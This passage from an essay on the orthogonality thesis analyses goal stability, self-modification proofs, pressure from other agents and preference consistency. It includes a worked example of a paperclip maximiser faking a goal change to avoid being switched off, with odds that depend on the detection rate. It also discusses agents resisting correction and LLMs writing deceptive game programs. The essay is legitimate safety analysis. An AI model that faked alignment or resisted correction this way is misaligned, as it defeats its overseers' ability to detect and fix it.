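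But counting is a poor way to judge how strong a limit is. Nearly all possible strings of a million letters are gibberish, and this has never been much of a restriction on novelists. The goals that don't fit are mostly rankings with no pattern to them at all, which nobody could describe or have any reason to want. By contrast, a goal that took a million words to write down would need only about 6 megabytes as plain text. An agent would need far more than that to understand it, but a highly intelligent agent would have most of that understanding already. (Christiano's worry that some goals would make an agent less efficient is a different one, and doesn't depend on running out of room.)

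Human values are the complicated goal that people care about most, and they fit in a human brain. Limited memory therefore can't prevent an agent with at least that much capacity from having values like ours, or equally complicated values that we would find horrifying. It could prevent a much smaller system from having either, while still allowing a simple goal such as making paperclips. If the limit makes any goals more likely, it is the simple ones, so it gives no reason to expect machines to be kind.

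Cannon ends up fairly close to this view. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* he still thinks Bostrom's statement is too strong, but he sees a great deal of value in a modified version. He says possible intelligences could differ in their final goals much more than we would guess from the humans and animals we know, and that failing to see this could be dangerous.

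## Can an agent stay intelligent if its goal is about its own mind?

Bostrom's remaining exception concerns minds that can change themselves. Most goals give such a mind a reason to keep both its intelligence and the goal, but a goal about the mind itself can lead an agent to give up the goal or, as in Bostrom's example of the desire to be stupid, its intelligence.

### Why agents normally keep their goals

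Arbital explains the normal case with an example in which somebody offers Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, a pill that would make him want to kill. He predicts that if he took it he would go on to murder people. He refuses because he judges that prospect by the values he has now, even though he might be delighted with his new values after taking the pill.

A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse an offer to make it care about people, if it expected to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and only a thousand by changing it. This is the goal-content integrity described in section 2. An agent with any other goal would have the same reason to refuse a change that would set that goal back.

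According to Arbital, the argument for preserving a goal doesn't also justify an agent in preserving its current beliefs. An agent that thinks the sky is green could refuse to become one that thinks it is blue, on the grounds that its future self would be mistaken. But it has a reason to look at the sky, because beliefs that respond to evidence will generally serve its goal better than beliefs that don't. A paperclip maximiser has no such reason to let its goal depend on what it sees, since it wouldn't expect to get more paperclips that way.

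Bostrom adds that the argument covers only final goals. If a paperclip maximiser learns of a better material for paperclips than steel, it should stop wanting steel. He also thinks that for software, keeping its goals matters more than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to care which copy survives, as long as something with its goals does.

### What the proofs show, and what they assume

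Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, though he allowed that some would want to modify them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when this prediction holds. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action and the utility function it will use next. It receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.9, the most it can get in total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

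Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug allows it to replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. Suppose it currently averages 0.5 per step, which is worth 5 in total. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Rewriting itself raises its score from 5 to 10, so it does.
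- A **realistic** agent scores the future with its present function, and foresees that a self which is satisfied with anything will play bad chess. If its average would fall to 0.1, the rewrite is worth only about 1, so it leaves the function alone.
- An **ignorant** agent also uses its present function, but it predicts the future as though the rewrite wouldn't affect its behaviour. It is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.

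Gandhi was realistic in this sense. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, all its later versions will also choose perfectly, judged by the original utility function, in every situation they actually reach. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a definite improvement. The newer proof also covers agents that pick at random between equally good options. But it doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chessboard program to report wins, because that would change the agent's evidence without changing its utility function.

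So goal-content integrity depends on how an agent is built as well as on how clever it is. It also depends on how well the agent optimises. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents whose choices can fall short of the best by some small amount ε. They proved that by step t such an agent may have changed so much that, compared with its original self, it loses up to

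min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

in expected future utility. The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most that the agent could possibly lose.

To see why, take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and suppose that a modification would ruin everything from 44 steps ahead onwards. The agent would then lose 10 units, but discounted to today, that is only 10 × 0.9^44 ≈ 0.097. This is within its margin of error, so it might go ahead. The agent loses almost nothing by its own discounted standards, but someone who used the discount factor only to keep the calculations manageable, and who cares about the distant future for its own sake, loses everything from that step on.

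Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, or a slightly wrong utility function, don't deteriorate in this way. They still reject any change that looks worse to them, so their error stays within a fixed limit. Tětek and colleagues stress that they are describing worst cases and that real agents may do better. Their limit is the same whatever the agent values. Clumsy self-modification would therefore threaten a kind machine's goal as much as a paperclip maximiser's, and there is no reason to expect either machine to drift towards kindness.

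Researchers who study "tiling" ask a similar question about trust. A property of an agent tiles if the agent has no motive to change it, so the property repeats from one moment to the next like tiles on a floor. Early work considered agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem implies, roughly, that a consistent proof system can't prove its own reliability, so such an agent struggles to justify trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) avoids this obstacle by using agents that reason with probabilities. The paper studies updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to in advance, and proves that under certain assumptions agents following the theory never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

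Some of those assumptions are demanding. In the most realistic of their proofs, the agent must know how good its later choice will be, though it needn't know what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. This leaves some room for a doubt that Arbital attributes to Christiano, who gave significant probability, though less than even, to the idea that powerful agents with limited computing power can stably hold only certain goals. For instance, an agent that retrains parts of itself might be able to check the results only against its own sensory data. That would be a real but unwelcome constraint on goals, since it could exclude human-friendly goals along with many others.

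These proofs also assume that the agent's utility can depend on what it does and what happens, but not on how its mind works. Everitt and colleagues and Tětek and colleagues call this modification-independence. Demski and colleagues call their version fairness, and think that any tiling theorem needs something like it, because otherwise an environment could penalize agents just for staying the same. The assumption matters most for Bostrom's exception, an agent that wants to be stupid. Such an agent cares directly about how its mind works, so the theorems don't apply to it.

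### The urgent desire to be stupid

An intelligent agent can have the goal of being stupid. A designer could give this goal to a brilliant planner, whose first plan for achieving it might also be brilliant. Armstrong grants that an agent with this goal might start at any level of intelligence, but he excludes such goals from his version of the thesis because the agent "won't stay there long".

He is right in the simplest case. If the agent halves its ability every day, it has 50 per cent left after one day, 25 per cent after two, and 0.8 per cent after seven. It might stop sooner if rewriting its own code takes at least 5 per cent of its original ability, because the fifth halving leaves it with about 3 per cent, too little for a sixth. An agent that foresaw this would write a script to carry out all the halvings while it was still able to.

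An agent that wants to be stupid might foresee that somebody could make it intelligent again. Once stupid, it couldn't prevent this, so if it wants to stay stupid for as long as possible, it should first build a caretaker to keep it that way. It needs all its intelligence until the caretaker is ready. It might spend years on engineering and on dealing with anyone likely to interfere, and to an observer it would look like any other ambitious agent.

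How long an agent that wants to be stupid stays clever depends on how urgent that desire is. Suppose that if it becomes stupid today, someone will find it and permanently repair it after 100 days. If it first spends 1,000 days setting up a caretaker, it can then stay stupid forever. It values being stupid today at 1 unit, and discounts the value of a later stupid day for each day it has to wait.

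| Discount per day | Value of becoming stupid now | Value of building the caretaker first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 368 |
| 1% | 63 | 0.004 |

The patient agent stays intelligent for nearly three years, while the impatient one gives up its intelligence at once. Giving it up at once becomes the better choice when the agent's discount rate is above about 0.18 per cent a day. Bostrom's example therefore depends on the word "urgent". Without it, the desire to be stupid could keep an agent intelligent for as long as the preparations took. The desire also has to be strong compared with the agent's other desires, since an agent that mildly wanted to be stupid and badly wanted paperclips would stay intelligent to make paperclips.

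When the caretaker takes over, the original agent stops being intelligent, but the intelligent caretaker still pursues the agent's goal of being stupid. For the caretaker, keeping another machine stupid is an ordinary goal about the outside world, so the caretaker has the usual reason, goal-content integrity, to preserve that goal. The original agent was unstable because the goal and the intelligence were in the same mind.

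Armstrong also finds it hard to see how an agent that wanted to be less efficient could have become intelligent. This is a good objection if the agent had to improve itself and wanted to be stupid immediately. But a designer could build it clever from the start, or an outside training process could improve its abilities whatever it wanted. It could also acquire the desire after becoming intelligent. A patient agent of modest ability might make itself cleverer in order to design a good caretaker. These routes seem unusual, so such agents would probably be rare, but the goal doesn't always prevent an agent from gaining the intelligence needed to achieve it.

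### Goals that refer to the agent less directly

*Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, broadens the exception to agents with desires about their own intelligence. Armstrong gives two further examples. In one, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of "the being I would be if I were more intelligent". A system's Gödel statement is a true statement that the system cannot prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct one for any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list.

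Suppose the agent can prove whatever follows from system 1, and that a cleverer version of it could use the stronger system 2. System 2 can't prove its own Gödel statement, so the weaker system 1 can't either. Upgrading to system 2 therefore doesn't help. Upgrading again to system 3 might, except that the being it would be if it were more intelligent now uses system 4. The target moves each time the agent gets closer. (This assumes that a more intelligent agent has stronger axioms. If it merely thinks faster, its Gödel statement stays the same.)

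The agent can never achieve this goal because "I" refers to a different mind after each upgrade. If the goal had always referred to the statement for system 2, proving it would be an ordinary mathematical project, and an agent with system 3 might succeed. An intelligent agent could still hold and pursue the version that changes with each upgrade, though it would never succeed. This makes the goal more like Arbital's hash of the universe than like the desire to be stupid, which an agent can satisfy easily.

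Armstrong's other agent wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. This goal is about other people, but it can still cost the agent its intelligence. Much depends on what those people can check. If they judge by conversation, the agent can stay clever and play dumb, which may take more cleverness than before. If they can inspect its code, it may really have to cut back. So we can't always tell from the wording of a goal whether it threatens the agent's intelligence. (Any agent might have to please such people in order to get something else it wants, but that is a matter of pressure from others, whatever its final goal.)

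Some goals about oneself are contradictory. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to fail at its only final goal. If it fails, it succeeds, and if it succeeds, it fails, so there is no consistent way to score the outcome, however intelligent the agent is. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists "self-referential contradictions" first among four challenges to the orthogonality thesis and to the related idea that very different agents will pursue similar instrumental goals. He concludes that the criticisms are "far from conclusive" but call for some caution about predictions based on these ideas. That seems fair, since the thesis covers only "more or less any" goal, which already allows for a few contradictory exceptions.

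A goal about one's own goals can be coherent and still not last. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by certain values, such as compassion. This agent wants its goals to change. If becoming compassionate was its only goal, it loses that goal by achieving it but keeps its intelligence. Bostrom suggests that some people who decide to have a child are in a similar position. They may not like children much, but they expect to love their own and may want to become people who do.

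A goal about one's own mind can also make the mind more stable. An agent with a final goal of never changing its final goals would have a second reason to refuse Gandhi's pill. Everitt and colleagues consider a utility function that penalises every self-modification as an easy way to prevent dangerous ones. They prefer not to use one because it would also discourage useful changes, such as those that make the agent compute faster without altering its behaviour. Whether a goal about one's own mind destabilises it therefore depends on what the mind must become to satisfy the goal.

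### Does every real agent have a goal about itself?

A more ambitious argument would extend the exception to every agent that tries to shape the physical world. Any such agent is part of that world. To plan well, it needs a world-model that includes itself, and a powerful agent would be too important to leave out. Its goal for the world is therefore partly a goal about itself.

The next step in the argument is that the agent must also value the accuracy of its world-model. Otherwise it could corrupt the model, come to believe that it had achieved its goal, and stop. If so, any powerful agent that wants paperclips must also want an accurate world-model.

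An agent can take account of itself without having a final goal about itself. A paperclip maximiser's plans might depend on its electricity use and the price of steel, but neither has to appear in its final goal. It can value an accurate model of the world instrumentally, because it makes more paperclips if it knows where the steel is.

An agent that wants paperclips would not corrupt its model of the world just to believe it has more of them. Suppose it can either make 1,000 paperclips or tamper with its own memory so that it will believe it has made a billion. It predicts the results of each option with its current model, which is still sound, and sees that tampering will produce no paperclips. So it makes the 1,000, even if it has no separate desire for a sound model. An agent that would rather tamper must want something else, such as a high reading on its internal counter, which tampering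 does produce.

It may still be difficult to build an agent that wants paperclips rather than readings. Everitt and colleagues' chess player might hack the board even though it would never rewrite its utility function. Theories of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it are also far from complete, as the strong assumptions in the tiling proofs show. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone knows how to build a paperclip maximiser, but they don't show that its goal is really about itself.

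### Giving up intelligence that has stopped being useful

An agent can also lose its intelligence without having any desire about it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain. He also mentions circumstances in which an agent might prefer to know or think less, for instance when it can consult a reliable expert or when acquiring knowledge takes more effort than it is worth.

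Bostrom's discussion of an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips suggests that agents with modest goals won't necessarily become stupid once they achieve them. After making the paperclips, the agent can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that they all meet the specification, so it could keep checking, with less to gain each time. If it has nothing better to do with its resources, even a tiny gain is worth having. It would therefore keep its intelligence, and might try to increase it.

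The sea squirt is different because its brain uses energy that it needs for other things. An agent has reason to shed intelligence only when keeping it would hinder its goal more than losing it would. By contrast, Bostrom expects an agent to put a very high value on becoming more intelligent if it has large ambitions and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

### What Armstrong's exclusion leaves out

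As with the limit on memory, the number of excluded goals doesn't show how much these cases matter. Every ordinary goal has a version that adds a wish to be stupid, so there are at least as many excluded goals as ordinary ones. But many of these would leave an agent's intelligence intact for a long time, because the wish may be too weak or not urgent enough to have an effect. The goals that reliably destroy an agent's intelligence are those that make stupidity urgent and more important than everything else.

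Armstrong argues that the thesis keeps "nearly all the relevant practical implications" without the goals he excludes. He is right about the usual worries. The goals of making paperclips, calculating pi and counting sand don't refer to the agent's intelligence, and neither do most of the harmful goals that people might give a machine. A superintelligent agent with one of these goals wouldn't lose its intelligence for the reason that the agent in Bostrom's example does, so we can't count on a dangerous machine wanting to be stupid.

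The exclusion matters more to people who want to build safe machines, because some of the goals they might choose are about the machine's own mind. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The designers might therefore want it to have a final goal of letting them change its goals, or of never becoming more capable than it is now. The second goal refers directly to the agent's intelligence, so Armstrong's restricted thesis doesn't cover it, although an agent might be able to keep such a goal indefinitely. The first is about the agent's goals and not its intelligence, so the thesis as worded does cover it, but the proofs about realistic agents don't apply to it. Designers would have to work out for each such goal whether an intelligent agent could keep it.

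## Can other agents give an agent reason to change its final goal?

An agent that has no wishes about its own mind may still have reason to change its final goal if other agents can see that goal and will treat the agent differently because of it. Bostrom lists two such reasons among his exceptions to goal-content integrity. The first is to signal that the agent can be trusted. A possible partner might refuse a good deal with an agent it doesn't trust, so the agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let the partner verify this. The second is that agents may have preferences about each other's goals, so an agent can gain by changing its own goal to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

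*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) had already made a similar point about threats. An agent could add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even if taking revenge would leave it much worse off, and reveal this to a potential attacker. If the attacker believes this and stays away, the agent never has to take revenge. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credited the idea to Carl Shulman and called it more interesting than his other exceptions, which concern memory and goals about oneself.

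Miller and colleagues developed these remarks into an argument against the any-environment claim. They think an agent will usually want to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its present goal better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its goal. Strictly, only the first condition matters, and the other two explain how changing its goal could serve the present one.

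### Giving up a goal in order to achieve it

Miller and colleagues argue that changing its goal can be an agent's best option even by the standard of the old goal. They imagine a villain with a gun and a neuroscanner, who will destroy everything you value unless the scanner shows that your values have changed. A paperclip maximiser facing such a villain couldn't save its paperclips just by behaving like an agent with some other goal, because the scanner would show that it still had the old one. The fairness assumption in section 3 excludes this sort of environment, so the proofs that agents keep their goals don't cover it.

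Suppose a paperclip maximiser's programmers are deciding whether to leave it running. If it keeps its goal, there is a 20 per cent chance that they will leave it running, and it would then make 1,000 paperclips. The expected number is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If it visibly adopts a mixed goal that gives weight to the programmers' welfare, the chance rises to 90 per cent, but the maximiser would make only 400 paperclips because it would spend its other resources on the programmers. The expected number is then 0.9 × 400 = 360, so it adopts the mixed goal.

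It might do better still by faking the change. If nobody detects the fake, it again has a 90 per cent chance of staying on, and it makes all 1,000 paperclips. If somebody does, it makes none. With a probability d of detection, it can expect

(1 − d) × 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 × (1 − d),

which is more than 360 whenever d is below 60 per cent. So the agent really changes its goal only if the programmers are fairly good at catching fakes.

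Miller and colleagues treat such cases as counterexamples to a form of orthogonality, as well as to goal-content integrity, because the decision to change depends on the agent's intelligence. More intelligence can make a real change of goal more likely, because a cleverer agent understands game theory better and will see more opportunities, or less likely, because it may also be a better liar. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximiser makes a real change only because, at its current level of intelligence, it would probably do worse by pretending. If it could reduce the chance of detection from 70 to 50 per cent, faking would be worth 450 paperclips instead of 270, and it would keep its old goal.

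### Promises, bargains and blackmail

Most of the other examples in the paper are about commitment. Suppose an agent gains 10 units if Alice is nice to it, and promises her a reward that would lose it 3 units. Once she has been nice, it has no reason to reward her. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets nothing. If it visibly came to hate breaking promises, she would be nice and it would end up with 7.

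An agent might keep its promises to protect its reputation, without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues think reputation is a weaker incentive for agents that can rewrite themselves, because an agent that ruined its reputation could regain trust by adopting a new goal, and so has less to lose. Others may also become suspicious if an agent doesn't make itself honest when everyone knows it could.

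Complete honesty isn't always the best choice, however. Suppose an agent is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, in which case the agent loses 100. If they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields, and the agent loses 20. An agent that can't lie will say so when its castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. This agent loses 50 on average. Attackers don't believe a known liar, so they can't tell whether its castle is strong, and it loses only 20 every time.

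An agent can benefit from being stubborn when it bargains. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80. Two such agents will get nothing. An agent might similarly make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody tries it. Miller and colleagues point out that the agent would first have to define blackmail. The bargainer who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 does not. If the definition covered both, the agent would have to refuse ordinary purchases like the latte.

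Their strangest example is a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips so that its enemies will make them to hurt it, which serves its original goal by adding paperclips. This fails if the enemies know its history and would rather frustrate the original goal. Depending on the situation, an agent might become more honest, stubborn or vengeful, or averse to a colour. Miller and colleagues say they are very uncertain about which changes would help an agent negotiate.

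### The ultimatum

Häggström (2021) gives the most extreme case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never simply been to maximise paperclips, though he could imagine another way to persuade it.

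A more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

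Häggström notes that this works if the captive follows either of the two classical decision theories. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. But it seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial proposal. That theory tells an agent to choose the best output for its decision procedure, taking into account everyone who predicts that procedure. If the stronger AI can foresee that threats won't work on this captive, it may have no reason to make them.

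The same reasoning applies to ordinary blackmail. In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Pruss (2015) describes a victim, Patrick, who follows causal decision theory and pays because paying is the better option once he has received the threat. But the blackmailer is a very good predictor, and wouldn't have risked threatening someone likely to refuse. Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, gives blackmail as an example of a case where, on the standard view, it would be better to be irrational. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* thinks a trivial calculation shows that "winning agents do not succumb to blackmail".

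Häggström's ultimatum combines a threat with an offer, which complicates the calculation. Suppose the paperclip maximiser would have made 10^18 paperclips if the stronger AI had left it alone. If it is the kind of agent that obeys, it receives the ultimatum and ends up with 10^17. If it is the kind that refuses, the stronger AI attacks anyway with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. Refusers can therefore expect (1 − q) × 10^18 paperclips, and do better whenever q is below 90 per cent. But the stronger AI might well attack anyway, since turning everything into paperclips would harm ecosystems. And if the paperclip maximiser could have made only 10^16 paperclips by itself, even a functional decision theorist should accept the offer of 10^17.

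So how an agent makes decisions affects how often it has reason to change its goal. An agent that follows causal decision theory might protect itself from blackmail by changing its goal in advance so that it hates giving in. Functional decision theory already lets an agent refuse without changing its goal, although the agent still has to convince blackmailers that it would refuse.

### Can the agent keep its goal and act as if it had changed?

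Bostrom raises the unusual case of an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which might become altruistic towards similar agents elsewhere because this would be evidence that they had become altruistic towards it. He adds that the agent might get an equivalent result by choosing at every moment to act as if it were altruistic.

Keeping the same final goal is harder when an agent needs other people's trust. The paperclip maximiser could treat its programmers well while they can switch it off, but they also need to know how it will decide once they can't. It might be able to reassure them without changing its goal if they could read its decision procedure and see that it keeps its promises.

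Open-source game theory studies agents of this kind. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its version, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so in the ordinary game both defect.

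One of their programs, DupocBot, defects unless it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, the same theorem that made trust difficult in section 3. It implies that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. DupocBot's code guarantees that if its cooperation is provable, it cooperates, so a proof exists. A player who replaced DupocBot with a program that defects would get 0 instead of 2, because the other DupocBot would defect too.

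The players can cooperate because their programs are readable. Their payoffs stay the same throughout, and neither has to start caring about the other. So an agent may not need a new goal if others care only about what it will do. If they care about the goal itself, as the villain with the neuroscanner does, the agent needs a new goal or a convincing fake.

The distinction partly depends on what a goal is. On Dennett's account, behaviour determines an agent's goals, so an agent that permanently acts in every situation as though it had a mixed goal does have that goal. On the functional-role account, the agent might still want only paperclips and have bound itself to behave otherwise.

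### How readable must a goal be?

Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could show others its code, or rewrite the code to make its goal more obvious. A group of agents could also submit to a program that inspects each agent and reveals only its utility function. Even an agent that wanted to hide its goal would reveal some of it through its actions, unless it acted against its own interests to mislead observers.

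Partial access may be useless if an agent can get around it. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always swap their program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players can do this, stable pairs of programs produce exactly the outcomes that are stable in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect. The paperclip maximiser's programmers are in a similar position. If agents could usually fake a change of goal successfully, an apparent change would no longer reassure sensible programmers, and even a sincere agent would lose its 90 per cent chance of staying on.

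Duclaux and colleagues also simulated the cases in between, using eight programs that receive imperfect information about which of the others they face. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 per cent confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every stable outcome was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative outcome became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed much less information, and those that required certainty needed complete information. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, and Duclaux and colleagues stress that a large gap remains between such toy programs and neural networks.

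Language models can already take part in games like these. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read 239 programs and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when class names were uninformative and 84 per cent when nearly all the names in the code were meaningless. They then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. When they told it to use deception, it sometimes wrote programs designed to mislead their opponents, but these programs didn't do substantially better than the ones they played against.

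In these games each model could read its opponent's previous program, but not the neural network that wrote it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that neural weights, unlike submitted code, are opaque. The models could also write a new program for every match. A partner who reads a program may therefore learn how an agent will act in one match, but would need to know the agent's goal to predict which program it will write next.

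Even a genuine change might not be permanent. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that changes its goal but hides a virus near its code that will later restore the old one. After the change, the agent no longer wants its old goal back, so it spends resources searching for anything its past self may have hidden. Other agents have the same worry and trust it less. In the paperclip example, a genuine change is better than openly keeping the old goal only if it gives the agent more than a 50 per cent chance of staying on, since 0.5 × 400 = 200.

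### One powerful agent, a few, or many

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment can ignore what others think and will probably keep its goal, while an agent that has to deal with a few powerful others will probably change its goal somewhat. In their example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values both products equally. Both expect this to produce more of what they originally wanted. Paperclips lose half their weight in one agent's goal but gain the same weight in the other's, so bargaining spreads the original goals across the agents without eliminating them.

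A series of such bargains can still end badly for an agent's original goal. Suppose the two allies meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They can expect 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks if they fight, or no paperclips and 150 thumbtacks if they give in. Giving in is better by their shared goal, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept another change that was worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser would have had less reason to trust an ally that valued thumbtacks only conditionally.

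The largest changes come when many agents compete. Miller and colleagues assume that resources are scarce, that falling slightly behind is fatal, that everyone has the same technology, and that nobody manages to coordinate to limit the competition. Each agent gives a fraction p of its goal's weight to being the kind of agent that others want to deal with, and the rest to things like paperclips. Suppose an agent needs 100 units a day to survive, and earns 100 × p ÷ (the average p). If everyone has p = 0.5, they all survive. If one agent moves to 0.51, the average rises, the others earn slightly less than 100, and they die unless they follow. This continues until p is close to 1 and almost nothing remains of anyone's original goal. (Competition can also eliminate agents without changing anyone's goal, which is a matter for section 8.)

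In their preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) predicted without qualification that an agent in this environment will abandon almost its entire original goal. The published version adds "under certain plausible conditions". The caution is sensible, because the prediction relies heavily on agents being able to read each other's goals. If they could see only behaviour, a pure paperclip maximiser could be an excellent partner simply because being one would keep it alive to make paperclips.

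The survivors also might not all share one goal. Miller and colleagues consider a world where agents can be aggressive or passive. Suppose that when an aggressive agent meets a passive one, the aggressive agent gets 10 and the passive one gets nothing. Two passive agents get 5 each, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 5 each. If everyone else were aggressive, an agent would do better by being passive, and if everyone else were passive, it would do better by being aggressive. The population settles at half aggressive and half passive, where both types average 2.5. Miller and colleagues also expect a former paperclip maximiser to keep at least a little weight on paperclips, because it would probably have made this a condition of every change to its goal.

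### What this does to the orthogonality thesis

These arguments do not refute the existence claim. The captive in Häggström's ultimatum is a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser until it rewrites itself, and it would have remained one if it had never met the stronger AI.

The arguments succeed against the any-environment claim if that claim is about which goals last. A sufficiently powerful agent that can read other agents' goals and rewards only one goal could get them to abandon almost any other. The few exceptions would include an agent that cares above all about never changing its goal. If the claim requires only that an intelligent agent could have the goal for a moment, even the ultimatum doesn't refute it.

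The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal in any environment is easy to refute. An environment might contain a powerful agent that destroys every paperclip maximiser, or one that pays intelligent agents to become stupid. Bostrom's thesis is weaker, so these cases don't count against it.

Other agents' influence matters for predicting what an intelligent agent will want after spending time among them. But they can't count on that influence to make the agent care about them, because they may be unable to reward a change of goal or detect a faked one. The paperclip maximiser in the example adopted a mixed goal because its programmers could switch it off. If they couldn't, it would expect 1,000 paperclips from keeping its old goal and 400 from changing it. Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

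## Must an intelligent agent's preferences be consistent?

Inconsistent preferences give others a different way to exploit an agent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A and 100 coins, and will pay a coin to swap what it has for something it prefers. In what philosophers call a money pump, a trader offers it C for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin. Each trade looks like an improvement to the agent, but after three of them it holds A again and has 97 coins. After 33 such rounds, it has one coin left.

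An agent with circular preferences could use up its resources even without a trader to exploit it. If it prefers a blue house to a green one, green to white, and white to blue, it might keep repainting until it runs out of paint. Using up everything it has to end up where it started doesn't seem very intelligent. This suggests another limit on the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent can't have circular or otherwise incoherent preferences. This would limit the form of a goal, whatever the goal is about.

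### What consistency requires

The usual standard comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery too.) They set four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
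- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y, as long as the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

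Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when we can describe it as maximising expected utility. That means we can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. If A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0, a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C averages 7, so the agent prefers it to getting B for certain. No such numbers exist for the agent in the money pump, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

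### Does intelligence come with consistency?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor uses these conditions to argue that intelligence and goals are correlated. Maximising expected utility exactly would take an unmanageable amount of computation in a complicated world. Weak agents therefore rely on shortcuts, and their preferences tend to fall far short of the conditions. Money pumps suggest that very intelligent agents will come close to meeting them. So it is awkward to combine low intelligence with consistent preferences, or high intelligence with very inconsistent ones. Taylor concludes that the no-extra-cost claim is false. The existence claim is also in doubt, in Taylor's view, because inconsistent preferences limit how intelligent an agent can be. (Taylor's other arguments mostly concern how goals change as an agent's understanding improves, which is the subject of section 6.)

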